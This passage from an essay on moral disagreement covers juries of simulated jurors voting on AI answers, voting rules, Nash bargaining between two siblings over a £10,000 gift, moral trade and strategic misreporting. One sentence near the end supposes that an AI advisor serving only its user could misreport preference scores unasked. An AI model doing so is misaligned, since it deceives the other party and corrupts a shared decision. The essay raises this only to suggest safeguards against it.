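*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes letting simulated jurors vote on what an AI should say. The system learns a compact profile of each person from their choices between pairs of answers. For each question, a language model writes several answers, the system ranks them using each juror's profile, and a voting rule picks the winner. From time to time, new people answer a small set of questions and their profiles join the jury.

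Freedman tested the idea on invented jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each juror's profile weighted care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Suppose an answer scores 2 for loyalty, −1 for equality and 0 for the rest. A typical sixteenth-century traditionalist, with weights of 0.8 for loyalty and −1 for equality, would give it a weighted total of 2.6. A typical modern progressive, with weights of 0 for loyalty and 1.2 for equality, would give it −1.2.

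The juries used four voting rules. Plurality counts first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Borda gives points for each place in a ranking, and Copeland counts victories in head-to-head contests. In seven of nine cases, juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four rules. Mixed-century juries did so on only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff usually picked the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite, while Borda and Copeland picked the twentieth-century jurors' favourite. The sixteenth-century jurors agreed with each other most, which probably helped them under the rules that depend on first choices.

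The jurors' weights were Freedman's own guesses, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. It still gives a good reason to agree on the voting rule before anyone sees the options, because the person who picks the rule has more power when people's values differ more.

Voting gives people shared rules for living together. People who lose a vote can keep their values and still accept the result, provided they think the procedure is fair and expect to win sometimes. Replacing old jurors should help such an agreement last. If values drift by at most δ between rounds of recruitment and the jury includes the last ω rounds, older members leave it at most (ω − 1)δ/2 out of date. A jury from five rounds could therefore lag by up to 2δ. By contrast, in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine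 several models' moral judgments and then retrain the models that differ most from the consensus. If a company did that to Maya's and Tom's advisors, it would remove the differences the siblings had chosen them for.

A vote doesn't help two people who want different things. Maya ranks the hostel first, then the clinics, then the nets, while Tom ranks the nets first, then the clinics, then the hostel. Under plurality voting, the hostel and the nets tie and the clinics get no votes. Instant runoff eliminates the clinics first, and Borda and Copeland produce a three-way tie. The rankings leave out the most useful fact, that both siblings like the clinics almost as much as their own first choice.

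### Bargaining over the £10,000

Bargaining theory uses this missing information. Suppose each sibling scores the options by their own moral view, with no gift as zero. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the option that gives the highest product of their gains, where each gain is measured from what happens if they fail to agree.

| Option | Maya's score | Tom's score | Product |
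|---|---|---|---|
| Hostel | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Mosquito nets | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Church-run clinics | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| No gift | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clinics win, and neither sibling has to change any values. If scores rise in proportion to the money, splitting it evenly between the hostel and the nets would give Maya 7 and Tom 6, so both do better with the clinics. No other split beats the clinics either.

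When scores are added, a person can change the result by using a larger scale, and multiplying them avoids this. If Tom scored everything out of 100 instead of 10, the totals would be 30 for the hostel, 104 for the nets and 88 for the clinics, so the nets he prefers would win. The products would be 200, 400 and 640, so the clinics would still win. Multiplying also means nobody has to decide whether a point on Maya's scale is worth the same as a point on Tom's, which matters because a Catholic and a utilitarian have no common unit.

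The siblings reach the same verdict for different reasons, using a shared rule. Higher drug prices could still change the verdict, since the nets win if Tom's score for the clinics falls to 4 and the clinics' product falls to 32. But if the siblings agreed on the method as well as the clinics, they can apply the method again before they sign.

### Moral trade

The siblings could do even better by also bargaining over other things that each of them controls. The philosopher Toby Ord called this "moral trade" in a 2015 paper of that name. In one of his examples, someone who cares most about animals gives some of her income to fight poverty, and in return someone who cares most about poverty becomes a vegetarian. Each thinks the exchange makes the world better, because each gives up something that matters less by their own moral standards than what they get.

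Maya might agree to spend all the money on the nets if Tom volunteers at the hostel every Saturday morning for a year. Suppose she gives this package a 9 because Tom would get to know the families. Tom also gives it a 9, because he gets the nets but loses some sleep. Their scores multiply to 81, which is higher than the product for the clinics.

Trades like this leave the siblings with compatible commitments and last as long as both keep their side. Ord points out that these trades require two kinds of trust. Maya has to believe that Tom will turn up on Saturdays and that he wouldn't have volunteered anyway, but she can check only whether he turns up. A shared record of what each sibling had already planned would help, but only if neither wrote it with a trade in mind.

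### What breaks a bargain

Some people won't put a score on certain options. If Maya believes that giving her father a lethal dose is murder, no number of Saturdays at the hostel will make up for it, and the offer itself may disgust her. In a 2007 study of Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found that offering people money to compromise over something they held sacred made them angrier, while a painful symbolic concession by the other side reduced their opposition. Tom would be just as unwilling to trade if he refused on principle to sign for the less effective gift, which would leave only the nets to bargain over.

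Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that people in radical moral disagreements also dispute what counts as evidence and whose expertise to trust. Common-ground tools don't address these disputes, so the siblings may have to settle for a rule about who decides.

Either sibling can also change the result by misreporting the score of a single option, although rescaling all of their scores has no effect. If Tom claims that the clinics are worth only 3 to him, their product falls to 24 and he gets the nets. Maya can do the same. If both siblings give their favourite 10, the clinics 3 and the other's favourite 1, the hostel and the nets tie at 10 and the clinics come last of the three charities at 9, even though honest scores would have selected the clinics, which both value at 8. An advisor set to serve only its user could misreport scores without being asked. The siblings can guard against this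 by scoring the options before they learn what the other wants, and by letting each other's advisors question the reasons for their scores.

Nash's rule also favors whoever loses less if the talks fail. Suppose the aunt's will sends the money to an international health charity if the siblings can't agree, and that this outcome is worth 7 to Tom and 0 to Maya. Tom would now refuse the hostel. Compared with the fallback, the nets give Tom a gain of 3 and Maya a gain of 4, for a product of 12. The clinics give Tom 1 and Maya 8, for a product of 8, so the nets win. The siblings' values and the facts about the charities haven't changed. Maya may sign only because the alternative is worse for her, which is the weakness Rawls saw in a modus vivendi. Software that reports only the winning charity would hide how much of the result came from the will. It could also calculate what the siblings would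 have chosen with equal fallbacks and show them both answers.

Finally, a bargain reflects only the scores of the people who take part. Suppose someone joins to speak for the homeless families and scores the hostel 10 and the nets and clinics 1 each. Multiplying the previous products by these scores gives the hostel 200, the nets 40 and the clinics 64, so the hostel wins. If someone else then joins to speak for the children at risk of malaria, and scores the hostel 1, the nets 10 and the clinics 8, the products become 200, 400 and 512, and the clinics win again. The result can therefore depend as much on who takes part as on anyone's moral framework, and no formula determines who should take part.

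In the decision about treatment, the siblings' father is the person most likely to be left out. Maya and Tom could reach a bargain that suits them both but that he would have hated. Before they score anything, they should ask him what he wants, or find out whether he wrote it down while he could.
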